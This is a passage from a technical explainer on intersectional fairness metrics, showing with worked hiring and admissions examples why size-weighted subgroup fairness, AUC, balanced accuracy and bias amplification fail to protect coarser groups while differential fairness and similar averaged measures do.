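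The auditor must also include every cell that has members. Empty cells can be left out because they have zero weight in every average. A small cell still affects the averages, and *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (2025) warns that single-attribute fairness can fail when most subgroups are treated fairly but some are very sparse. If the auditor in the hiring example leaves out the 50 Black women as too few to measure, the other three cells have an ε of 0.300. But the ε for sex among all applicants is 0.312, which is above that supposed ceiling.

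## Why subgroup fairness at the intersections does not

In the hiring example, all four combinations of race and sex pass subgroup fairness at γ = 0.03, but women as a whole and men as a whole both fail:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selections at the overall rate | Difference | Size-weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 450 | 261 | 231.75 | +29.25 | 0.029 |
| White women | 400 | 184 | 206 | −22 | 0.022 |
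| Black men | 100 | 60 | 51.5 | +8.5 | 0.0085 |
| Black women | 50 | 10 | 25.75 | −15.75 | 0.016 |
| Men | 550 | 321 | 283.25 | +37.75 | **0.038** |
| Women | 450 | 194 | 231.75 | −37.75 | **0.038** |
| White applicants | 850 | 445 | 437.75 | +7.25 | 0.007 |
| Black applicants | 150 | 70 | 77.25 | −7.25 | 0.007 |

White women are 22 selections short and Black women are 15.75 short, both within the limit of 30. Together, women are 37.75 short.

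An auditor who checked only the intersectional subgroups would miss unfairness to a broader group. *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* argues that a system would be hard to justify socially if it treated most subgroups fairly but not a group such as all women.

### Why the gaps add up

The size-weighted gap ignores whether a group gets too many selections or too few. If we keep the sign, the gap for a group g is

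d(g) = Pr(g) × (Pr(accept | g) − Pr(accept)).

Multiplying out the brackets gives

d(g) = Pr(accept and g) − Pr(g) × Pr(accept).

The first term is the share of all applicants who belong to g and are selected. The second is what that share would be if the employer selected members of g at the overall rate. Nobody belongs to two cells, so both terms for a coarser group are the sums of its cells' terms. For a group of m cells,

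d(group) = d(cell 1) + d(cell 2) + … + d(cell m).

For women, the sum is −0.022 − 0.01575 = −0.03775. A sum can fall outside the range of its terms, unlike the averages in the proof for differential fairness.

Gaps in opposite directions offset each other when cells are combined. Black men have 8.5 selections too many and Black women 15.75 too few, so Black applicants are 7.25 short, a smaller gap than in either cell. Checking the cells therefore exaggerates the problem for race and understates it for sex.

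The signed gaps of all the cells add up to zero, because the whole population has exactly the overall rate. A group and the people outside it therefore have equal and opposite gaps, which is why men and women both score 0.038. We can also write the size-weighted gap as

Pr(g) × (1 − Pr(g)) × |rate inside g − rate outside g|.

For women, this is 0.45 × 0.55 × 0.1525 = 0.038. The formula explains why, as Kearns and colleagues remark, an auditor may ignore a group if either the group or its complement (everyone outside it) is a small part of the population. The gap can never exceed 0.25, because the first two factors multiply to at most 0.25 and the third is at most 1.

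The false-positive form of subgroup fairness has the same weakness, because its signed gaps add up in the same way.

### How large a coarser group's gap can be

Suppose every cell is within γ, and a coarser group consists of m of the k cells. Its signed gap is a sum of m numbers between −γ and γ, so its size is at most mγ. The other k − m cells have an equal and opposite total, which is at most (k − m)γ in size. Both limits apply, so the group's size-weighted gap is at most

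min(m, k − m) × γ.

In the hiring example, each sex consists of two of the four cells, so the guarantee is 2γ, or 0.06.

*Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* gives an example that reaches this limit, with four cells of ten people each. The model gives a favourable prediction to 90% of people in the two cells that share one value of the first attribute, and to 10% in the other two. The overall rate is 50%, so every cell scores 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1. The paper contrasts this with a gap of 0.4 for the first attribute, but that figure leaves out the size weight. With it, each of the attribute's two groups scores 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, twice the score of each cell.

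The broadest groups, which are the ones laws usually name, get the weakest guarantee, and it weakens further as the number of attributes grows. With ten attributes of two values each, there are 1,024 cells, and a single-attribute group such as women contains 512 of them. The guarantee for women is then 512γ, which rules nothing out unless γ is below about 0.0005, because no gap can exceed 0.25. A group that fixes nine of the ten attributes contains only two cells, so its guarantee is 2γ.

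For example, suppose the 1,024 cells are equal in size, and an employer selects 60% of the people in each cell of men and 40% in each cell of women. The overall rate is 50%, so each cell's size-weighted gap is 0.1 ÷ 1,024, or about 0.0001. The size-weighted gap for women as a whole is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, which is 512 times as large. The ε for the cells is ln 1.5, or about 0.41, the same as the ε for sex.

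An organisation can therefore sometimes report a lower γ for its cells by recording more attributes. In this example, γ is 0.05 if the auditor records only sex and 0.0001 if they record all ten attributes, although the employer's decisions are the same. Under differential fairness, recording more attributes never lowers ε.

An auditor could try to compensate by setting a stricter limit for the cells. To guarantee 0.03 for each sex in the hiring example, the limit for the four cells would have to be 0.015, and every cell except Black men would fail. With ten attributes, the limit would be 0.03 ÷ 512, or about 0.00006. Hardly any real system could meet that limit, which equals 0.06 of one selection among 1,000 applicants.

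### The worst union of cells

A union of cells can have a larger gap than any group that an attribute describes. An auditor can find the union with the largest gap by taking all the cells with positive signed gaps, because adding a negative cell or leaving out a positive one would reduce the total. The positive and negative size-weighted gaps cancel out over the whole population, so this union's gap is half the sum of the cells' absolute size-weighted gaps.

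In the hiring example, the cells with positive gaps are white men and Black men, so the worst union is men. Half the sum of the four gaps is 0.038, and no other union scores higher.

In the gerrymandering example, where the classifier accepts only Black men and white women, each combination of race and sex scores 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. Both sexes and both races score 0, but Black men and white women together score 0.25, the highest possible value.

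An auditor can use this calculation to restore automatic protection. If half the sum of the cells' gaps is at most γ, every union of cells, including every coarser group, passes at γ. With 32 cells, the auditor can add up 32 gaps instead of checking more than four billion unions.

But chance differences also add up, because the sum counts every cell's gap as positive. Suppose an employer tosses a coin to decide whether to select each of 10,000 applicants, who are spread evenly over 1,024 cells. Half the sum of the gaps would typically be about 0.06, even though the procedure favours nobody. The test is therefore more useful when the cells are few and each contains many people.

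### The size weight is the cause

Subgroup fairness lacks the intersectionality property because of the size weight, not because it uses differences or compares groups with the population.

Without the weight, a group's gap is simply

|Pr(accept | g) − Pr(accept)|.

The averaging argument then applies again. If every cell's rate is within ten percentage points of the overall rate, the rate for any union of cells is too, because it is an average of the rates of its cells.

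The hiring example gives these unweighted gaps:

| Group | Gap from the overall rate |
|---|---|
| White men | 6.5 points |
| White women | 5.5 points |
| Black men | 8.5 points |
| Black women | 31.5 points |
| Men | 6.9 points |
| Women | 8.4 points |
| White applicants | 0.9 points |
| Black applicants | 4.8 points |

The largest gap among the cells is 31.5 points, and no coarser group has a larger gap. This is an example of the result by Yang and colleagues, which covers demographic parity.

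In *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness*, Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018) contrast subgroup fairness, which is additive, with differential fairness, which is multiplicative. They expect the additive form, together with the size weight, to make estimates of γ somewhat more stable. But a measure can use differences and still have the intersectionality property, as the unweighted gap does.

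#### What the weight is for

Kearns and colleagues include the weight for statistical reasons. They prove that, with enough data, the size-weighted gaps in a sample are close to their true values for every listed group at once. This guarantee depends on the total number of people in the sample, not on the number in each group.

In the hiring example, suppose the applicants are a random sample from a larger pool. The measured selection rate for the 50 Black women would typically be off by about six percentage points, compared with about two points for the 450 white men. Multiplying by the size weights turns these errors into about 0.003 and 0.010. The weighted figure is more precise for the smaller group because the weight shrinks the error along with the gap.

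Without the weight, the auditor would need enough people in every cell to estimate its rate.

### A limit on ε also limits γ

Differential fairness at the cells guarantees a level of subgroup fairness for every coarser group. Let H be the highest selection rate in any cell, L the lowest, and D the difference between them.

**Step 1: limit the difference using both outcomes.** For selections, differential fairness requires H ≤ e^ε × L. Subtracting L from both sides gives

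D ≤ (e^ε − 1) × L.

For rejections, it requires 1 − L ≤ e^ε × (1 − H). Subtracting 1 − H from both sides gives

D ≤ (e^ε − 1) × (1 − H).

**Step 2: add the two inequalities.** Since L + 1 − H equals 1 − D, the sum is

2D ≤ (e^ε − 1) × (1 − D),

and solving for D gives

D ≤ (e^ε − 1) / (e^ε + 1).

**Step 3: apply the size weight.** The selection rates inside and outside any union of cells both lie between L and H, so they differ by at most D. The group's share of the population multiplied by the share outside it is at most ¼. Every union of cells therefore has a size-weighted gap of at most

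¼ × (e^ε − 1) / (e^ε + 1).

| ε for the cells | Largest ratio allowed | Largest possible γ for any union of cells |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.11 | 0.012 |
| 0.223 | 1.25 | 0.028 |
| 0.69 | 2 | 0.083 |
| 1.10 | 3 | 0.125 |
| 2.30 | 10 | 0.205 |

For small values of ε, the limit is roughly ε ÷ 8. This limit can't be lowered in general, because some systems reach it. For example, if an employer selects 55.6% of one half of the applicants and 44.4% of the other half, ε is 0.223 and each half scores 0.028.

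An auditor who wants every coarser group to pass at γ = 0.03 can therefore check that the cells' ε is at most 0.24. The employer's model has an ε of 1.10, which guarantees only that the coarser groups' gaps are at most 0.125, although the largest actual gap is 0.038.

Step 1 needs limits on both selections and rejections. The 80% rule limits only selections, so it guarantees less. If an employer selects everyone in one half of the applicants and 80% of the other half, it passes the 80% rule, but each half has a size-weighted gap of 0.05.

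#### A low γ does not limit ε

In the hiring example, the employer could reject every Black woman and still pass at γ = 0.03, although ε would be infinite. A stricter limit doesn't solve this, because an employer can reject everyone in a small enough group and still meet any positive limit. If an employer with 10,000 applicants selects nobody from a cell of ten and half of every other cell, no union of cells has a size-weighted gap above 0.0005.

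An auditor who knows the cell sizes can divide γ by a cell's share of the population to find how far that cell's rate can be from the average. In the hiring example, Black women are 5% of applicants, so γ = 0.03 allows their selection rate to be up to 60 percentage points from the average, which rules nothing out. Keeping their rate within five points would require γ = 0.0025.

### Tests on real data

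Islam and colleagues tested whether the intersectionality property holds for γ on the COMPAS, Adult, HHP and HMDA datasets. They computed γ for different sets of protected attributes and looked for cases where removing an attribute raised it. With the intersectionality property, that could never happen. Every dataset had one such case:

| Dataset | Broader groups | γ | Finer groups | γ | Increase |
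|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Gender | 0.0656 | Race and gender | 0.0604 | 0.0052 |
| Adult | Gender | 0.0434 | Gender and nationality | 0.0431 | 0.0003 |
| HHP | Age | 0.0469 | Gender and age | 0.0241 | 0.0228 |
| HMDA | Race and ethnicity | 0.0167 | Race, gender and ethnicity | 0.0163 | 0.0004 |

The violations in Adult and HMDA are tiny. An increase of 0.0003 equals three decisions per 10,000 people. The Adult violation disappears if the auditor uses all three attributes, because γ for race, gender and nationality together is 0.0455, higher than for any single attribute or pair. In HMDA, every single attribute has a lower γ than the cells, and only the pair of race and ethnicity has a higher one. An auditor who checked all the cells would therefore have underestimated γ for a single attribute only in COMPAS (by about 8%) and HHP (by almost half).

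HHP comes close to the mathematical worst case. Each age group consists of two cells, one for each gender, so the γ for age can be at most twice the cells' value of 0.0241, or 0.0482. The actual figure is 0.0469. The two cells in the worst age group must therefore have gaps in the same direction, each of at least 0.0228. Outcomes in HHP depend heavily on age and hardly at all on gender, as seen earlier in the ε figures, so splitting by gender mostly divides each age group's gap between two cells.

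These results show that violations occur in practice, but four datasets are too few to show how often. Another experiment by Islam and colleagues suggests that the violations matter. They trained models to have a low γ, then computed the size-weighted gap for cells and single-attribute groups. On all four datasets, a single-attribute group had the largest gap. In the models they trained for differential fairness, a cell always had the largest ε.

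Molina and Loiseau cite a separate 2019 study in which Kearns and co-authors compared size-weighted unfairness for intersections and for single attributes. Across several datasets and types of classifier, the two measures were sometimes uncorrelated, sometimes correlated and sometimes equal. An auditor therefore can't rely on a typical relationship between them.

### Listing the coarser groups

This is consistent with what Kearns and colleagues claim for subgroup fairness. Their definition protects the groups on the auditor's list, and they intended the list to include coarser groups. For example, a list modelled on the Facebook policy they cite would include Black women, Black people and women. If the employer's auditor used such a list, the auditor would find that women and men fail at γ = 0.03.

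The problem arises when an auditor lists only the cells, as researchers sometimes do. Foulds and colleagues, for instance, list only the cells when they estimate γ in their work on Bayesian modelling, to cover the same groups as differential fairness.

The disagreement is therefore about how much more computation and data a longer list of groups requires. Foulds and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor could in principle list every coarser group, but say this quickly becomes infeasible both computationally and statistically. Kearns and colleagues consider the statistical problem minor. They calculate that the data needed to estimate figures for 2^d groups to a given accuracy grows only in proportion to d, the number of attributes. For ten attributes with two values each, moving from 1,024 cells to the full list of 59,048 groups would require at most about 1.6 times as much data. This estimate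 applies to size-weighted gaps, not to the selection rates of small groups.

Checking a finished system against a list of cells and coarser groups is computationally easy if the auditor keeps the plus and minus signs of the size-weighted gaps. Without the signs, the auditor can't tell whether two cells' gaps add up or cancel out. The computation becomes difficult when the list is too large to check one by one and the auditor has to search for the worst group.

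Islam and colleagues expect most applications to have few cells, and a spreadsheet can then handle the full list. The stronger objection in these cases is that an auditor may not realise the coarser groups need their own checks.

In experiments on several datasets, *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* found that leaving single-attribute groups off the list during training could also make a model less fair to them, even when it satisfied subgroup fairness for the cells. Leaving out groups defined by two attributes had a similar but smaller effect on the Adult data, and including them did not make the model less fair to the other groups. The paper recommends listing the single-attribute groups, the two-attribute groups and the cells.

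## How to tell whether another fairness measure protects coarser groups

An auditor may want to compare something other than selection rates, such as how often a model rejects qualified applicants. A limit that holds for all the cells also holds for every coarser group if the measure meets two conditions:

- A group's figure is always a weighted average of its cells' figures.
- The criterion limits only how far apart the largest and smallest figures can be, or how far any figure can be from a fixed value.

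As in the proof for differential fairness, combining cells then cannot widen the range of figures, so coarser groups meet any limit that the cells meet.

Subgroup fairness fails the second condition because of its size weight, and adding such a weight to another measure can cause the same problem. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) measures the largest difference in error rates between overlapping groups of online comments, such as those that mention Christianity and those that mention both Christianity and Judaism. This measure meets the second condition, but the paper reports a size-weighted variant to reduce sensitivity to small groups. The paper compares the broader groups directly, so it doesn't need automatic protection. An auditor who computed the weighted variant on the cells alone could miss a larger gap in a coarser group.

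### Finding the weights

Most fairness figures divide one count by another. Suppose a group's figure is A/B and its cells' figures are A₁/B₁, A₂/B₂ and so on. Both counts add up across the cells, so

A/B = (B₁/B) × (A₁/B₁) + (B₂/B) × (A₂/B₂) + …

This is a weighted average in which each cell's weight is its share of the denominator. An auditor can find the weights just by checking who is in the denominator.

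Suppose the employer in the hiring example later learns which of the women were qualified:

| | Black women | White women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified and selected | 8 | 160 |
| Qualified and rejected | 12 | 40 |
| Unqualified and selected | 2 | 24 |
| Unqualified and rejected | 28 | 176 |

The true positive rate is the share of qualified people the model selects, and the false positive rate is the share of unqualified people it selects. Accuracy is the share of decisions that are correct. Precision is the share of selected people who are qualified.

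| Figure | People in the denominator | Black women | White women | All women | Weight of Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | Qualified | 40% | 80% | 76.4% | 9.1% |
| False positive rate | Unqualified | 6.7% | 12% | 11.3% | 13.0% |
| Accuracy | Everyone | 72% | 84% | 82.7% | 11.1% |
| Precision | Selected | 80% | 87.0% | 86.6% | 5.2% |

The weights differ from row to row, but each figure for all women lies between the figures for the two cells.

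Filippi and colleagues reach the same result by a different method. They keep only the relevant people, such as the qualified ones, mark each as a success or a failure, and treat the share of successes as a selection rate. Their formula for accuracy mistakenly counts a prediction as correct only if the true and predicted outcomes are both positive. It should count every case in which the two outcomes agree, and the argument works with that correction.

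They don't specify which measures their method covers. Looking at the denominator adds some measures that aren't a simple share of any set of people, such as the F1 score, which combines precision and the true positive rate. It equals twice the number of qualified people selected, divided by the number selected plus the number qualified. The numerator and denominator both add up across cells, so the F1 score is also a weighted average of the cells' scores.

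#### Calibration at a fixed score

A model is calibrated if its scores match actual frequencies. For example, 70% of applicants with a score of 0.7 should be qualified. At a fixed score, each cell's weight is its share of the group's members with that score.

Suppose 10 Black women and 40 white women have a score of 0.7, and 5 of the Black women (50%) and 30 of the white women (75%) are qualified. Overall, 35 of the 50 women are qualified, or 70%, so the score is calibrated for women as a whole even though it overstates Black women's chances by 20 percentage points. But if the rate for every racial group of women is within five points of the score, the rate for all women must be too.

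The guarantee covers the size of each group's error, but not the difference between two groups' errors if the auditor ignores whether the score is too high or too low. Suppose a model gives everyone a score of 0.5 and the four cells are the same size. 40% of white women are qualified, compared with 60% of each other cell. Every cell has an error of ten points, so the cells look equal. But the errors for Black and white women cancel out, which leaves women with an error of zero and men with an error of ten points.

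### What researchers have proved

*Auditing and Achieving Intersectional Fairness in Classification Problems* (Morina, Oliinyk and colleagues, 2019) proves the intersectionality property for six criteria modelled on differential fairness. Two of them apply to an organisation's data before any model is involved. The "impact ratio" compares rates of a favourable outcome between cells, and "elift" compares each cell's rate with the population's. In the Adult census data, 30% of white men and 6% of Black women have high incomes, so the ε for the impact ratio is at least ln(30/6), or about 1.61.

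The other four criteria describe a model. Three compare one rate each: the selection rate, the true positive rate, or the false positive rate. The fourth, equalized odds, compares both true and false positive rates. If two criteria each have the property, then so does the requirement to meet both, so equalized odds needs no separate proof.

Morina and colleagues reuse the original proof for differential fairness, replacing selection rates with the new rates. For elift, their proof covers only cells above the population's rate, but the same argument works for cells below it. They leave calibration to future work, but the averaging argument above covers it at a fixed score.

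Yang and colleagues prove a more general result. It uses a group's confusion matrix, which is a table like the one for qualified and unqualified women, with shares instead of counts. A coarser group's matrix is a weighted average of its cells' matrices. The result covers any measure of unfairness that is quasiconvex in the group's matrix, which means that its value for an average never exceeds the largest value among the parts. For these measures, if every cell is within the limit, every coarser group is too. They include the gap between a group's true positive rate and the population's, as well as measures that aren't weighted averages themselves. The two conditions at the start of this section therefore guarantee that a measure protects coarser groups, but a measure can do so without meeting them.

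#### The min-max ratio

Ghosh, Genuit and Reagan (2021), in *Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons*, propose a simple way to extend existing measures to intersections. An auditor computes the measure for every cell and divides the smallest value by the largest. A result of 1 means that the cells are equal. They don't prove anything about coarser groups, but the averaging argument covers most of their examples:

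- For true positive rates, the weights are the cells' shares of qualified people.
- Conditional statistical parity compares selection rates among people who share a legitimate characteristic, such as a required licence. The weights are the cells' shares of those people.
- The group benefit ratio divides the number of people selected by the number who are qualified. The weights are the cells' shares of qualified people, as long as every cell has some.
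- Two measures for ranked lists compare how often each group's members appear near the top and how much attention they receive on average. The weights are the cells' shares of members.

For models with several possible outcomes, Ghosh and colleagues compute the min-max ratio for each outcome and take the smallest. The result equals e^(−ε), so this measure is differential fairness in another form.

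Another fairness measure compares whole distributions of scores using Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. A limit on the divergence between every pair of cells also holds for coarser groups, even though the divergence isn't a weighted average. A coarser group's distribution is a mixture of its cells' distributions. Because the divergence is convex, the divergence between two mixtures is at most the average divergence over pairs of their cells, which can't exceed the largest.

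Their case study uses a model that predicts whether law students will pass the bar exam. The false negative rate is the share of people who passed but whom the model expected to fail:

| Groups compared | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Lowest divided by highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight cells of gender and race | Asian women, 0.24% | Black men, 6.53% | 0.04 |
| Gender | Women, 0.63% | Men, 1.74% | 0.36 |
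| Race | White, 1.02% | Nonwhite, 2.58% | 0.40 |

As expected, the ratios for gender and race are closer to 1 than the ratio for the cells. The disparity would look much smaller with true positive rates, which are 100% minus the false negative rates. They range from 93.5% for Black men to 99.8% for Asian women, a ratio of 0.94, even though the model is 27 times as likely to make a false negative error about a Black man who passes as about an Asian woman who passes. The false negative and true positive versions both protect coarser groups, so an auditor can't use that property to choose between them.

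#### α-intersectional fairness

Maheshwari, Bellet and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Without Leveling Down*, propose a measure that also takes account of how well the worst-off cell fares, because a model can lower ε by making the best-off cell worse off. Let b be the best performance in any cell and w the worst, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their printed formula for unfairness is

α × (1 − w) + (1 − α) × (1 − b) / (1 − w),

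where α (alpha) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the balance between the two parts. They state that a limit on this figure for the cells also holds for coarser groups.

As printed, the formula doesn't have that property. Its second part is highest, at 1, when all groups perform equally well, so closing a gap can raise the measured unfairness. Suppose the cells' performance ranges from 50% to 90%, and men and women both average 70%. With α = 0.5, the unfairness score is 0.35 across the cells but 0.65 across men and women.

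The property holds if we subtract the ratio in the second part from 1. The score then falls whenever the worst performance rises or the best performance falls, as happens when the range narrows. In the example, the score is 0.65 for the cells and 0.15 for the sexes. Maheshwari and colleagues seem to have intended this formula. They compare a model whose performance ranges from 50% to 60% with one that ranges from 65% to 95%, and report that which model is fairer changes at α = 0.81, a result that only the corrected formula gives.

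However, the paper's experimental results appear to use the printed formula. On CelebA, a dataset of face photographs, false positive rates for an ordinary model range from 8% to 36%. With α = 0.5, the printed formula gives about 0.29 and the corrected one about 0.57. The reported average is 0.31, much closer to the printed formula's result. Auditors using this measure should check which formula their software applies.

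Maheshwari and colleagues state the result for any performance measure, but their proof averages probabilities, so it works for true positive rates and accuracy but not for a measure such as AUC, discussed below.

#### Multicalibration

Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and co-authors introduced in 2018, requires a model's scores to be calibrated within every group on a list, including groups that overlap. If the list contains every cell and the same limit on calibration error applies at each score, the averaging argument extends that limit to every union of cells.

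A measure protects coarser groups automatically only if it does not weight groups by size. Maheshwari and colleagues include multicalibration among the definitions that use size weights and so may fail to protect small groups. With these weights, coarser groups need their own checks, as they do under subgroup fairness.

Islam and colleagues don't think multicalibration addresses unequal outcomes, because it concerns whether predictions are reliable, not who receives a job or a loan. A model can be perfectly calibrated for every cell and still select a much larger share of people from some cells than from others.

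### Which measures protect coarser groups

The table assumes that every cell has enough people in the denominator for its figure to be defined. Unless a row states otherwise, the criterion limits the ratio or difference between the highest and lowest figures.

| Measure | Each cell's weight in a coarser group | Does a limit for the cells carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | Share of members | Yes |
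| True positive rate | Share of qualified members | Yes |
| False positive rate | Share of unqualified members | Yes |
| Equalized odds | As for the two rates above | Yes |
| Accuracy | Share of members | Yes |
| Precision | Share of selected members | Yes |
| Group benefit ratio | Share of qualified members | Yes |
| Calibration error at a fixed score, limited for each group | Share of members with that score | Yes |
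| Difference between the sizes of two groups' calibration errors | None, because errors can cancel out | No |
| Divergence between score distributions | Share of members, applied to the distributions | Yes |
| α-intersectional fairness | As for the performance measure | Only with the corrected formula |
| Size-weighted gap (subgroup fairness) | None, because gaps add up | No |
| AUC | None, because it also compares people in different cells | No |
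| Balanced accuracy | Two sets of weights at once | No |
| Bias amplification | None, because it subtracts one ε from another | No |
| Differential fairness within each department | Share of members in that department | Within each department, but not across departments |

### AUC

AUC ("area under the curve") measures how well a model ranks people. It is the probability that a randomly chosen qualified person has a higher score than a randomly chosen unqualified one. An AUC of 1 means a perfect ranking, and random scores would give 0.5.

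*A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning* (2023) notes that an auditor can apply the min-max ratio to performance measures such as AUC. The calculation is possible, but the result for the cells doesn't protect coarser groups. Suppose a model gives four women these scores:

| | Unqualified woman | Qualified woman | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| White women | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |

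The four women form four pairs of one qualified and one unqualified woman. The model ranks three pairs correctly, but it scores the unqualified white woman (0.8) above the qualified Black woman (0.2). The AUC for women is therefore 0.75, below the AUC of either cell.

If Black men and white men each have one unqualified member with a score of 0.1 and one qualified member with a score of 0.9, both cells have an AUC of 1, and so do men as a whole. All four cells then have the same AUC, but the ratio of women's AUC to men's is 0.75.

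The drop can be much larger. Suppose nine of ten Black women are qualified and one of ten white women is, with the same four scores as before. The ten qualified and ten unqualified women form 100 pairs, and the model ranks 81 of them wrongly, because each of the nine qualified Black women scores below each of the nine unqualified white women. Each cell still has an AUC of 1, but the AUC for women is 0.19.

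This happens because a coarser group contains pairs of people from different cells, which the cells' own AUCs leave out. An employer who ranks all the women on a single list compares such pairs, and would interview unqualified white women before qualified Black women.

An auditor can restore the property by also comparing people across cells. For every ordered pair of cells, the auditor computes the probability that a qualified person from the first has a higher score than an unqualified person from the second. The AUC of any union of cells is a weighted average of these figures, so it lies within their range. With four cells there are 16 figures, including the four ordinary AUCs. In the first example, the figure for qualified Black women against unqualified white women is 0, so the auditor would see the problem.

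Balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate (the share of unqualified people whom a model rejects), has a related weakness. Each of a broader group's two rates is a weighted average of its cells' rates, but the two use different weights, so the group's balanced accuracy can fall outside the range of its cells' values. Suppose a model selects every Black woman and rejects every white woman. In each cell, one rate is 100% and the other is 0%, so balanced accuracy is 50%. If 90 of 100 Black women and 10 of 100 white women are qualified, both rates are 90% for women as a whole, so their balanced accuracy is also 90%. If men's balanced accuracy is 50% in each cell and overall, the sexes differ by 40 points even though every cell has the same balanced accuracy.

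### Bias amplification

The intersectionality property doesn't extend to bias amplification, the classifier's ε minus the data's. Suppose the four cells are equal in size:

| Group | Selection rate in the data | Classifier's selection rate | Classifier's rate divided by the data's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 20% | 20% | 1 |
| White women | 60% | 20% | 0.33 |
| Black men | 60% | 60% | 1 |
| White men | 20% | 60% | 3 |
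| Women | 40% | 20% | 0.5 |
| Men | 40% | 60% | 1.5 |

For the cells, the highest selection rate is three times the lowest both in the data and under the classifier, so ε is ln 3 in both cases and the bias amplification is zero. But women and men have equal selection rates in the data, while the classifier selects men at three times the rate of women. The bias amplification for sex is therefore ln 3, or 1.10.

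Moving to coarser groups can't raise the ε of the data or the classifier, but it can lower the data's ε much more than the classifier's. The only guarantee is that bias amplification for a coarser group can't exceed the classifier's ε for the cells, because the data's ε is never below zero. In this example, the amplification reaches that limit.

The figure for the cells doesn't reliably reflect even the cells' own selection rates. The classifier cuts white women's selection rate by two thirds and triples white men's, but the figure doesn't change because the highest and lowest rates stay the same.

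The same caution applies to comparisons between models. Morina and colleagues suggest measuring the increase or decrease in bias from one model to another as e raised to the difference between their ε values. A comparison computed over the cells doesn't show which model treats women and men more equally, so an auditor has to repeat it for each attribute.

Someone who wants to judge a model against the data can instead use the last column of the table, which is the group benefit ratio if we take the selections in the data as correct. The ratio ranges from 0.33 to 3 among the cells, which exposes the change, and from 0.5 to 1.5 between the sexes. A limit on how much it varies between cells does carry over to coarser groups. As with bias amplification, using this ratio means accepting the disparities already in the data.

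### Fairness within departments

Islam and colleagues define differential fairness with confounders for cases like the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s. Women had a lower overall admission rate there, which a study traced to their applying more often to selective departments. A university meets the definition at level ε if its admissions are differentially fair at level ε within every department.

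This protects coarser groups inside each department. If the limit holds for all four combinations of race and sex in the history department, it also holds between women and men there. But the limit doesn't carry over to the university as a whole, as the earlier admissions example showed.

A simpler case shows where the proof of the theorem by Islam and colleagues goes wrong. One department admits 80% of applicants and another admits 20%, regardless of sex. A hundred men and a hundred women apply, but 80 of the men choose the first department and 80 of the women choose the second:

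| | First department | Second department | Overall admission rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 64 of 80 admitted | 4 of 20 admitted | 68% |
| Women | 16 of 20 admitted | 16 of 80 admitted | 32% |

Within each department ε is 0. Across the university, men's admission rate is 2.125 times women's, so ε is ln 2.125, or 0.75.

The proof starts correctly, by writing each overall rate as a sum over departments. In this example, the ratio is

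(0.64 + 0.04) / (0.16 + 0.16) = 2.125.

The second equality in the proof then divides each department's terms by the rate at which that department admits women. That means dividing the first term in each sum by 0.8 and the second by 0.2, which gives

(0.8 + 0.2) / (0.2 + 0.8) = 1.

Dividing the top and bottom of a fraction by the same number leaves it unchanged, but here the number changes from one department to the next, so the ratio changes.

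The theorem does hold if all groups apply to the departments in the same proportions. Call those proportions v₁, v₂ and so on, and the admission rates a₁, a₂, … for men and b₁, b₂, … for women. Fairness within departments means that each a is at most e^ε times the matching b, so

v₁a₁ + v₂a₂ + … ≤ e^ε × (v₁b₁ + v₂b₂ + …).

The two sides use the same weights, so the limit also applies to the overall rates. The same argument works for rejections and with the sexes swapped.

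When the proportions differ, a weaker limit holds. If the share of one group that applies to a department is never more than r times the share of any other group, each term in the sum can grow by at most a further factor of r, so the overall value is at most ε + ln r. In the example, the shares differ by a factor of four, so the limit is ln 4, or 1.39, while the actual value is 0.75.

Two guarantees do not extend from the departments to the university, although Islam and colleagues rely on the theorem to extend them. One limits differences in expected benefit, and the other limits what someone can infer about an applicant from the outcome. In the example, men's expected benefit from applying is more than twice women's, and learning that an applicant succeeded more than doubles the odds that the applicant is a man.

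Whether the university is to blame is a separate question. Someone who thinks applicants choose their departments freely would see nothing to correct. Islam and colleagues note that gender discrimination varies by field and strongly influences which subjects women choose, so the choices that explain the gap may themselves reflect unfair treatment.

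## Estimating fairness when intersections contain few people

If the 1,000 applicants in the hiring example are a sample from a larger pool, the cells' selection rates are only estimates. The employer selected 10 of 50 Black women, or 20%, and the 95% Wilson confidence interval for that rate runs from about 11% to 33%. For the 450 white men, it runs from 53% to 62%.

If we keep Black men's rate at 60% and move only Black women's rate across its interval, ε ranges from 0.60 to 1.67. The employer might select Black men at anywhere from 1.8 to more than five times the rate of Black women.

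Adding attributes makes the problem worse, as Foulds and colleagues show with the Adult census data:

| Attributes | Median people per group | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 14,719 | 9,216 |
| Gender, nationality | 5,195 | 963 |
| Gender, nationality, race | 172 | 5 |

### The price of dropping the size weight

Kearns and colleagues proved a limit on the sampling error for size-weighted rates. It shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of people in the whole sample. Islam and colleagues derive a similar limit for differential fairness by applying the same theorem inside a single cell, so n is the number of people in that cell.

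Both theorems cover every classifier that a developer might choose from some class, so the limits also grow with the flexibility of the class. If the model is already finished, a simpler formula (Hoeffding's inequality) shows the difference in cost. Suppose there are 1,024 cells, and the auditor wants 95% confidence that every estimate is within five percentage points. The required n is

ln(2 × 1,024 / 0.05) / (2 × 0.05²) ≈ 2,124.

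To estimate the size-weighted rates, the auditor needs 2,124 people in total, but the unweighted rates require 2,124 people in every cell, or about 2.2 million overall.

However, the guarantee that needs less data is of little use for small cells. If a cell holds 0.1% of the population, its size-weighted rate can't exceed 0.001, so an auditor who guessed zero would be well within five percentage points of the true value.

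Islam and colleagues acknowledge that removing the weight requires more data. They consider this manageable because two or three attributes already give a more nuanced picture than one, and organisations can often collect enough data for that many. In the Adult data, though, using three attributes produces an intersection with only five people.

### Why a fair system can look unfair

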